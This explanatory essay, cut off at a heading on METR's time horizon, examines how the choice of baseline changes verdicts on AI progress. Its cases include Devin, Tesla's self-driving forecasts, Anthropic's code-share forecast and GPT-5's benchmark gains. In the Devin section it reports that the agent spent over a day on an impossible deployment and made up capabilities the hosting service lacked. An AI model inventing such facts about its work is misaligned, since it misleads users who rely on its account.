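# How the Choice of Comparison Baseline Shapes Verdicts About AI Progress

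## What a comparison baseline is and how it produces a verdict

In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), a baseline is whatever someone compares a system's result with in order to judge it. Researchers measure a system by counting something, such as the errors in a machine's translation, the programming problems a model solves, or the crashes per million miles of a driverless fleet. The quantity they count is the metric. "The program made 150 errors in 1,000 sentences" is a measurement. "The program is better than last year's" and "the program is worse than a professional" are verdicts, and each requires a second number, the baseline's error count. Public argument about AI consists largely of verdicts, and speakers often leave the second number out, so one commentator can call a system a breakthrough and another can call it a failure after reading the same test results.

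### Four baselines and one example

Four baselines recur in discussions of AI progress. A vendor claim is a statement by the maker or seller about what a system does or will do. A prior system is an earlier AI system to which a newer one is compared. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Economic usefulness is whether using the system leaves someone better off after its costs, including the cost of checking and correcting its output.

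An invented example can illustrate all four baselines. A translation program makes 150 errors in 1,000 sentences. Its predecessor made 300 errors in the same sentences, the program's maker promised 50, and a professional translator makes 80. It costs $100 to have the professional translate a text from scratch and $60 to have them check and correct the program's draft.

A single test of the program supports five correct verdicts, each based on a different comparison. Compared with its predecessor, the program is a clear success, because it halved the errors from 300 to 150. Compared with its maker's promise of 50 errors, it is a failure, with three times as many. It makes nearly twice as many errors as a professional, who makes 80. As a source of drafts, it saves $40 of every $100. A client who will accept nothing worse than a professional's work cannot use its output unchecked.

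The 40% saving holds only if the corrected draft is as good as the professional's own translation, and only for a customer who would otherwise have paid the $100. An agency that already pays people $75 to correct the old program's drafts saves $15, or 20%, by switching. A charity that would otherwise have left the text untranslated saves nothing; it spends $60 and has to decide whether the translation is worth the money. The counterfactual baseline is what would have happened without the system, and it differs between customers.

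Real systems get split verdicts like this. The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one scale for comparing models with each other. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give part of the reason, which is that benchmark designers often calibrate their tests to register progress over past AI rather than to measure the distance from human performance.

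### Difference, ratio and share of errors removed

Once a baseline is chosen, the gap between it and the system is usually expressed in one of three ways. If the baseline makes *b* errors and the system makes *s*, the difference is *b* − *s*, the ratio is *s* ÷ *b*, and the share of errors removed is (*b* − *s*) ÷ *b*. The translation program makes 150 fewer errors per 1,000 sentences than its predecessor, which is a ratio of one half, or 50% of errors removed.

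Many benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers instead of the number of errors, so people tend to take the ratio of the scores. How the same gains rank depends on which of the three ways of expressing them is used.

| Gain in accuracy | Difference | Ratio of scores | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 points | 1.10 | 10% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 50% |
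| 98% to 99% | 1 point | 1.01 | 50% |

A system whose score rises from 90% to 95% cuts its errors from 10 in 100 to 5, and one whose score rises from 98% to 99% cuts them from 2 to 1. The first gain is five times as large in percentage points, but both gains remove half of the errors. A rise from 50% to 55% is larger than either when measured as a ratio of scores, although nine-tenths of that system's errors remain. Epoch AI faced this choice of measure when it compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which are successive models from OpenAI. It measured the gains in raw percentage points, but conceded that moving from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than moving from 50% to 55%.

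The better measure depends on the use. Someone who pays to fix each mistake cares how many mistakes disappear, which is five per hundred in one case and one per hundred in the other. Someone who wants to run a system unattended may care more about the share of mistakes that disappear, because halving the error rate doubles the average number of tasks between failures. But this share becomes erratic near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, 98% and 99% are one question apart, so a single lucky guess can halve the errors.

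Medical researchers have measured how much this choice can sway a judgment, and one of their experiments uses the same pair of numbers. Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, asked audiences of Swedish general practitioners whether they would take medication to reduce their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Of those who answered, 68% said yes. When then asked whether they would take medication to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% said yes, though the benefit is identical. The same doctors answered both questions, always in that order, which weakens the design, but the researchers doubted that this could explain the whole fifty-point drop.

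The "50%" question left out the starting risk, which readers guess badly. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, ran an experiment on the BBC News website. Some visitors read that eating mushrooms lowered the chances of mild cognitive impairment by 50%. Others read that the rate was about 9 in 100 among people who ate more mushrooms and 19 in 100 among people who ate fewer. Asked for the higher rate, readers of the 50% version were off by a median of 11 points, while those who had seen both rates had a median error of zero. Anyone who reports a gap can avoid this problem by giving both the system's figure and the baseline's.

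A company that has missed a target can use the same latitude. The translation company promised to cut errors from 300 to 50 but only got them down to 150. It can truthfully advertise that it delivered 60% of the promised improvement, since it cut 150 errors out of a promised 250. A critic can just as truthfully write that the program makes three times the promised number of errors. Both are comparing the program with the vendor claim.

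### Metric, test conditions and threshold

People who seem to be arguing about a baseline are sometimes arguing about the metric. Counting errors per 1,000 sentences gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a reversed meaning. Suppose 10 of the program's 150 errors change the meaning, compared with 20 of the professional's 80. If only those errors count, the program makes half as many as the professional, though the baseline is still the same professional's work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list metric and baseline as separate parts of an evaluation in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They also warn that evaluators may confuse a metric with the quality they set out to measure, and then be unable to ask whether the metric suits that quality.

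Test conditions are the circumstances in which the results were obtained: the kind of text, the time limit, the software settings, and whether a dictionary was available. They matter on both sides of the comparison. If the testers ran the old translation program with poor settings, and it would have made 200 errors with good ones, the new program has removed a quarter of the errors, not half. Badly tuned old methods also make new ones look better in published research. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) examined papers on machine learning for networks of linked items and found that in 67.1% of them, at least one method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already reported for it.

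Some researchers remove the difficulty by running the baseline themselves. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), AI agents try to improve the code of existing machine-learning projects, and the baseline is each project's original code, run on the same hardware with the same time budget and scoring. Its designers preferred this to a human expert's attempt or a published score, which someone might have tuned on a different evaluation. A win is therefore evidence that the agent's changes improved the code, but gives no evidence of how well a human would do.

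The threshold is the level a result must reach before someone calls it good enough. A reader who wants the gist of a foreign newspaper may accept the program's 150 errors per 1,000 sentences, or even 300. A hospital may find even the professional's 80 too many. The reader and the hospital can agree that the program makes nearly twice as many errors as the professional and still disagree about whether to use it.

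Baselines and thresholds are easy to confuse because thresholds are often defined in terms of baselines, as they are in AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic describes one of its thresholds as "double the rate of progress", and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. This ninefold trend is the baseline. Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years of progress in one, so the threshold is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold within a year. An analyst who estimated the ordinary gain at fourfold would arrive at a 16-fold threshold under the same policy.

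Models can score well for a long time while their work still falls below a threshold. In the Epoch trial that Hong and colleagues described in October 2026, the two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee's work, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. One model had already reached the threshold on a simpler task, drawing a basic chart. It produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

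Thresholds also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie, or mark both as bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The paper explains this with a simple model in which voters reject both answers when the better one falls below their threshold. A higher threshold leads to more rejections but can leave the order of the two answers unchanged. Closer scrutiny would have a similar effect, since voters who notice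 more flaws think less of the same answer. Chen and colleagues count both changes as voters becoming pickier.

### The full form of a claim

A complete claim about an AI system specifies the system, task, metric, baseline, conditions and date. For the translation program, it might be: "In March 2026, version 2 translated 1,000 sentences from German appliance manuals into English without human correction. Two reviewers counted 150 errors, compared with 300 for version 1 on the same sentences with the same settings." This is too long for a headline, but readers who do not know the task may apply the figure to contracts or poetry, and if the date is missing they may assume it describes current software.

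Researchers often leave these parts out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of the papers whose full text they could analyze, 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from evidence about particular models. On Epoch's index, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, a gap about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Much of that 10.45-point gap comes from assumed test dates; among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the evaluations, so their audit doesn't show how many conclusions a stronger model would overturn.

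One proposal is a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model version, the means of access, the evaluation date and the type of comparator. Other proposals focus on the baseline itself. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI developers' model reports, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), which concerns the equations of fluid flow, recommends that every article justify its choice of baselines in a separate passage. None of these practices is settled. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices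 for valid and transparent AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge."

### Why people who accept the same numbers still disagree

Suppose four people see the six figures from the translation example. An engineer on the project wants to know whether last year's methods worked, and points to the halved errors. An investor who bought shares because of the company's promise is deciding whether to believe the next one, and points to the threefold miss. A translator who wonders whether to fear for their job points out that the program's work is worse than a professional's. The owner of a translation agency is deciding whether to buy the software, and is pleased to save 40%. All four accept the figures, but each has picked the baseline that bears on their own decision. Further testing of the program won't show which of those decisions matters most.

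People can also disagree when they use different kinds of judgment without noticing. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. One person could cite the site as evidence that the models got much better, and another as evidence that users are no happier with the answers.

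The same figures also support different expectations. A booster, someone inclined to judge AI progress as large, will see that errors fell from 300 to 150 and expect the next version of the translation program to halve them again to 75, overtaking the professional. A skeptic, someone inclined to judge it as small, will recall that the company promised 50 errors and the program made 150, and will discount the next forecast. Each bases their expectations on the baseline they favor.

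Other disputes are about a number. The translator may insist that correcting the machine's draft takes far more than $60 worth of work. If it takes more than $100 worth, using the draft costs more than translating from scratch, and the agency owner is losing money. The two of them can check the cost by timing the job.

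## Company claims compared with what was later delivered

Vendor claims are the easiest of the four baselines to find, because companies publish and date them, but forecasts, launch demonstrations and reported scores fail in different ways. A forecast can fail because the date passes before the system does what was predicted, or because nobody settled in advance what would count as success. A launch demonstration can be genuine and still mislead, since the company picked the task. A reported benchmark score may be correct, but the older systems it is compared with may have been tested under worse conditions, or the benchmark may cover only a small part of what the announcement implies. Microsoft, for example, claimed human parity in translation in 2018 based on one set of Chinese news stories.

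### Devin's launch and trial

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) announced a program that takes a request in plain English and then plans, writes and tests the code by itself. To support the title, Scott Wu's start-up, Cognition, showed Devin building and publishing a small website, fixing a bug in an open-source algebra library and doing a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The company also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system.

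Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, about 570 problems. Sampling error could move the score by about three points either way, much less than Devin's twelve-point lead over the best earlier model working unassisted. Which earlier result Devin is compared with matters more. When testers told earlier models exactly which files to edit, the best one resolved 4.80% of problems. Devin's score is about three times that figure and seven times the best unassisted result. Devin wasn't told which files to edit, but it did have a browser, a code editor and the ability to run its code and try again.

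In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported that their team at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks, of which three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Devin moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of a person's time. It spent more than a day on a request to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that doesn't support this, and made up capabilities the service didn't have. One team member worked for several hours on Devin's attempt at a different feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

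Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to the 13.86% that Cognition had reported ten months earlier. The match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and 20 tasks are too few to distinguish a true success rate of 5% from one of 35%. Still, a buyer who took the score literally would have expected most jobs to fail. The title and the demonstrations suggested otherwise. A system that succeeds 15% of the time would need about 47 attempts to produce the seven demonstrations in Wu's post. Wu does not say how many attempts Cognition made.

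An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had much the same experience. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that Devin fully completed one of ten tasks and partly completed another, at a cost of $212. Neither trial was a controlled test. The Answer.AI team graded its own results, sometimes generously. One of its three successes was a set of research notes with code that did not quite work. The more damaging finding for a buyer was that Husain and colleagues could not tell in advance which tasks would succeed, so someone would have had to check all of them.

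### The benchmarks companies choose to print

Devin's announcement relied on one benchmark. Most announcements of new models include a table of benchmarks chosen by the company. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 companies and research organizations released in 2025. They read press releases and blog posts, but not research papers and model cards, the more technical documents that companies publish about a model. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned, 231 in all. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

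The researchers then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories according to what each benchmark's designers say it measures, and compared these categories with how companies described the same benchmarks. One of the three researchers did the sorting and the other two reviewed it, so the study has no measure of how often independent readers would agree. Even so, the mismatches are large. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as evidence of "reasoning", and Elon Musk's company xAI once listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence".

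Baack and colleagues argue that benchmarks in announcements have become "narrative devices", which a company selects and labels to tell a story of progress. As support, they count 36 benchmarks that developers helped create and then used to score their own models. They also cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In July 2025, outside reviewers estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology answers, but more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came afterward.

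These counts are better evidence that companies select benchmarks than of why they do. A company releasing an image model has reason to use tests that a maker of coding models ignores. Companies also have to replace saturated benchmarks, where scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. The 63.2% figure is a share of distinct benchmarks, so a test that one company used once counts as much as AIME 2025.

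Reporting only favorable benchmarks misleads readers whatever the company's motive. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which one scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. Each will win about ten. If each company reports only eight of its wins, both will publish a table in which their own model wins every comparison, and every number in both tables will be correct. A reader who relies on one of those tables is using a baseline that the company chose after seeing the results. Benchmarks that both companies report are a better guide, and an outsider's tests of both models under the same settings are better still. It also helps to look for tests that a company reported for its last model but dropped for this one.

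### Musk's dates for self-driving

Forecasts are easier to check than scores, partly because they can be compared with what had happened by the stated date. In October 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. By the end of 2017 the trip had not taken place, and Tesla's cars had a driver-assistance system that a person had to watch constantly. In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, most of them customers' own cars converted by a software update. Tesla had none at the end of 2020, although its rival Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix that October.

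Musk also promised that Tesla owners would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination. The promise goes back to 2014, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping*. In early 2025 he was confident this would be possible in many US cities by the end of the year. In April 2026 he moved the date to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

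A version of the coast-to-coast drive has now happened. A June 2026 article in The Next Web mentions a 2,833-mile run without an intervention, about eight years late and with software that still requires an attentive driver. The article gives the average distance between interventions as about 25 miles.

Tesla has also delivered robotaxis, but far fewer than the promised million. It began its service in Austin in June 2025 with safety drivers aboard and started driverless rides in January 2026. In late May it had 42 cars authorized for driverless operation in Texas. By mid-November it had registered 1,507 there, 186 more than Waymo, though a registered car may not yet carry passengers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, noted at the end of November that riders had logged only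 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel. Even with every registered car in service, the Texas fleet would be about 0.2 percent of the promised million.

Mileage figures need the same care. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that the fleet's miles without a safety monitor in the car rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million in early September. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that it was unclear whether this total includes supervised driving, so the two figures cannot be used together to measure growth. Waymo has driven over 200 million miles. In October Musk declared victory over Waymo after a week in which Tesla drove more miles in Austin. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over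 Waymo*, reported that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally that week.

Tesla's service in late 2026 is a tiny fraction of what Musk promised for 2020, but many times larger than it was in the spring. It is well behind its main competitor everywhere except in Texas parking lots and during one week in Austin. These comparisons don't cover how often the cars crash.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

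On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it in twelve months. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he also said that programmers would still need to specify the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He did not say whose code he meant, but three days later Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced".

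The six months ran out in September 2025. In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim against public statements and private conversations with employees, and judged that the forecast had failed. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into code that other staff might use. Including single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90%.

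Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company calls this figure conservative because it cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and because the remainder includes lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote. Its executives' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experiments. In January, however, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying the share across the company was "pretty much 100%".

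Other figures come from different kinds of evidence. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to spot AI-written functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Sonar, which asked people to estimate the AI-written share of their own code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports a company statement, and another article in Fortune (2026) gives a range for businesses other than Anthropic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that carry a visible trace of AI.

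| Source | Whose code | What counts | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is using AI to code?* | US developers' public Python code | Functions a classifier attributes to AI | December 2024 | 30.1% |
| EconoTimes | 979 survey respondents, all AI users | Code AI "generated or significantly assisted" | 2025 | 42% |
| Fortune | Most other businesses | No definition given | January 2026 | 20–40% |
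| Semafor | Google | New code that AI generated | April 2026 | 75% |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Merged lines traced to Claude | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | AI developers' public projects | Pull requests with traceable AI use | Mid-2026 | 17% |

The 17% is a minimum, and the true figure may be much higher. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched public projects for commits (saved changes) by Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code. They found 28,154 by looking up the program's own account, the method most adoption studies rely on. When they also counted commits with the program's signatures in their messages, the total rose to 850,157.

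Even within one company, the share of code credited to AI depends on the formula. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed, excluding pasted text. If a programmer accepts 60 characters, types 20 and pastes 20, AI's share is 75% by that formula and 60% if the total includes pasted text. It isn't clear which formula, if either, Google used for its own 75% figure.

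These shares don't measure how much more work gets done. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and has Claude add 900 lines of little value, Claude writes 90% of the code but the engineer gets almost no more done. Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90% of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic says that an eightfold rise in lines merged per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

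Amodei's forecast failed by a wide margin if "the code" meant everybody's code. If it meant merged code at Anthropic, the forecast missed its deadline but was close to true about eight months later. It might have come true in 2025, but only by the broadest count, which includes throwaway scripts.

### Missed dates and real progress

By October 2025, Amodei had missed his forecast for AI-written code, but AI's share of merged code at Anthropic had still risen from low single digits to perhaps half in about eight months. If he had forecast 40%, the same result would have counted as a success. A shortfall depends on how much was promised as well as on the system, and some of the disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 was likewise a reaction to the build-up.

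Tesla's fleet shows how quickly the inference can go wrong. In June 2026 The Next Web described the fleet as shrinking, with 42 authorized cars. If the counts are comparable, it grew about 36-fold in the next six months. Devin's poor trials were an equally bad guide to the future of coding agents. According to Anthropic, models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. Devin itself stayed in use. In their census, Khosravani and Mockus counted 215,998 Devin commits in 7,050 public projects by November 2025. Cognition reported in its own review of that year, which its partner WWT published, that customers' merge rate for Devin's pull requests had doubled. However, commits measure activity, and the doubling is another vendor claim.

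If the people closest to a system miss a date by years, the problem was harder than they thought, and their next date deserves less trust. Sometimes the people who were promised a capability never get it. Musk's million robotaxis were to run on Hardware 3, the computer Tesla presented at the same 2019 event. In April 2026 he conceded that the roughly four million cars with that computer cannot drive unsupervised.

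Eventual delivery does not prove that a promise was reasonable, and boosters who treat it as proof make the opposite mistake. The date was part of the claim, so the claim was wrong if delivery came late. A drive completed in the mid-2020s shows that the goal was possible, but it is weak evidence that Musk had good grounds in 2016 for expecting the drive by 2017. The product delivered may also differ from the one promised. The long drive had a supervising driver, and the robotaxis are cars in Tesla's own fleet, over half of them a model that did not exist in 2019.

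One miss is not strong evidence of bad forecasting. Redwood Research took Amodei's "three to six months" to imply a chance of about 65% that his forecast would come true within six months, which left 35% for a miss. Someone who had put 70% on a miss would have given the actual outcome twice the probability that Amodei did, an advantage that forecasters call one bit. Redwood's author, who had expected a miss, claimed a slightly larger advantage. That is a modest penalty for Amodei, since a good forecaster should miss about one in three predictions made with 65% confidence.

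Repeated misses are stronger evidence of overconfidence than a single miss. If Musk had given each of his dates for the drive, the robotaxis and sleeping at the wheel an 80% chance, and the three were independent, the chance of missing all of them would have been less than 1%. They are not independent, because a delay in the same software would delay all three, but the record is still a reason to discount the next distant date. Tesla's near-term dates may be more reliable. In October 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, announced a launch in Dallas for the following month, and by December 2 Cybercabs were operating there.

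### Holding companies to their words

From 2016, Tesla sold an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability", for which customers paid up to $15,000. It renamed the option "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in March 2024. Owners with Hardware 3 now need a new computer, but as of June 2026 Tesla had not set a price or date for it. That month, The Next Web reported, owners discovered that Tesla had inserted the word "supervised" into their old purchase agreements. A US class action over Tesla's advertising and its statements between October 2016 and August 2024 is under way. Although the cars are much better than in 2016, the promise is the right baseline for these customers because it is what they paid for. Investors who bought shares because of the dates Musk gave have a similar complaint.

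Redwood Research gives a further reason in Anthropic's case: the company asks the public to trust its account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. It criticized Amodei less for making a bold forecast than for failing to admit plainly that the forecast had missed. It also worried that such criticism would discourage executives from making specific predictions, which, unlike "soon," can be proven wrong. It asked for more of these predictions, with clear terms for settling who was right.

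These are judgments about candor and forecasting, and they require different evidence from a judgment about capability. A reader would need to know what Amodei knew about Anthropic's code, and whether he corrected the impression he gave, to judge whether he was candid in October 2025, and would need a series of his predictions to judge whether he forecasts well. Neither kind of evidence would show how good Claude's code was. Similarly, Musk's missed dates are not evidence about whether a Cybercab can take a passenger across Dallas.

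## Benchmark scores compared with those of earlier systems

An earlier system is a firmer baseline than a promise because someone has measured both sides of the comparison. Commentators still have to choose which earlier system to use, how far back to go, whether to include running costs, and what scale to measure the gap on. Those who made different choices reached opposite verdicts on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025.

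### Which predecessor to compare GPT-5 with

Some commentators took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was hitting a wall. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* rejects that view and attributes it to expectations. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, GPT-4 was a leap over GPT-3 in 2023, and people had since used "GPT-5" to mean the next generation of AI. The newsletter judged that GPT-5 was not a similar leap over its rivals or OpenAI's own recent models, and that nobody should have expected one. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found that the model scored in the same range as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a set of PhD-level science questions and did not beat Grok 4 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

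The Epoch Capabilities Index puts all these models on one scale. In the scores Epoch AI had calculated by September 2026, GPT-5's lead ranges from 2.5 points to nearly 24, depending on the baseline.

| GPT-5 compared with | Release of the older model | GPT-5's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.1 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 2.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | 20.6 |
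| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23.8 |

GPT-5's lead over o3-pro, OpenAI's previous best, is small enough to be measurement error. GPT-5 scored 150, which is within Epoch's 90% interval for o3-pro of 146.0 to 151.3. GPT-4o was only nine months old but almost as far behind as GPT-4, because it was not a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o had also been the default in ChatGPT, so someone who had never switched to o3 got a model that scored about 20 points higher in a day. This is why Wildeford's subtitle calls GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

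Cost changes the verdict again. At OpenAI's list prices, a million output tokens (fragments of words) cost $80 from o3-pro and $10 from GPT-5. A buyer would see the same or slightly better quality at an eighth of the price as a large gain. But price per token is only a rough guide to cost per task, since one model may use far more tokens than another to solve the same problem.

GPT-5 also came out 58 days after o3-pro. Epoch finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen nearly linearly by about 14 points a year, which is 2.2 points in 58 days. GPT-5 gained 2.5 points, about what that trend predicts. GPT-4 had faced much less competition. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that after February 2024 the lead changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

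In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper that describes the index's method, Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Many people had felt the opposite. Ho and colleagues suggest this may be because users saw the gain gradually, through notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 such as GPT-4o and o3. *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* likewise attributes the feeling of a slowdown to frequent releases with smaller improvements. But Ho and colleagues concede that their estimates for the oldest models rest on sparse data and may be unreliable. The standard index now starts in 2023 and leaves out GPT-3.

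Epoch AI measured the two jumps in percentage points on individual benchmarks and found dramatic gains both times. It picked widely cited benchmarks from each period, especially ones where the older model struggled. Those benchmarks leave the newer model the most room to gain, so this method is good at showing that each model could do new things but poor at showing which jump was larger.

### Benchmark points have no fixed size

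Suppose a company releases a new math model every year. The first version solves only easy problems, the second also solves medium ones, and the third solves hard ones too. One examiner writes a test with 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard problems. The three versions score 20%, 80% and 100%, and progress appears to slow down. Another examiner writes a test with 20 easy, 20 medium and 60 hard problems. The same three versions score 20%, 40% and 100%, and progress appears to speed up.

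Both tests rank the versions correctly, but the size of each gain depends on how many problems the examiner wrote at each level. Lewis (2026) makes this argument about AI benchmarks in general in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A higher score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, but showing how much better, or whether the pace is changing, requires a scale with equal units. In Lewis's example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test when a friend gets 4 is probably better at math, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

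Saturation makes matters worse, since a fourth version of the math model could not score above 100% on either test, however good it was. By the time GPT-5 was released, earlier OpenAI models had already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Epoch AI found that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had scored more than trivially were similarly saturated, so almost none could compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 directly. The Capabilities Index and the time horizon, a measure from the testing nonprofit METR, are two attempts to compare models across a wider range of ability.

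### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch assumes that each model has a single capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *α*. The expected score is then

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If *α* is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% when its capability is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower, so models with the last two scores are three units apart. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

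Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These anchors are arbitrary. An earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7, and a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. However, Epoch describes the scale as linear in its guide to the index, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

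Lewis objects that the equal spacing comes from the choice of curve. The data don't require a rise from 27% to 50% to represent one unit of capability on every benchmark of the same steepness, and a nearly straight line fits the scores about as well as the S-curve. Lewis concedes that swapping the curve would change the broad picture little and would mainly alter the size of small gaps, such as the one between o3-pro and GPT-5.

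In Epoch's September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Newer models have since ranked higher on the index.

### How METR measures time horizon

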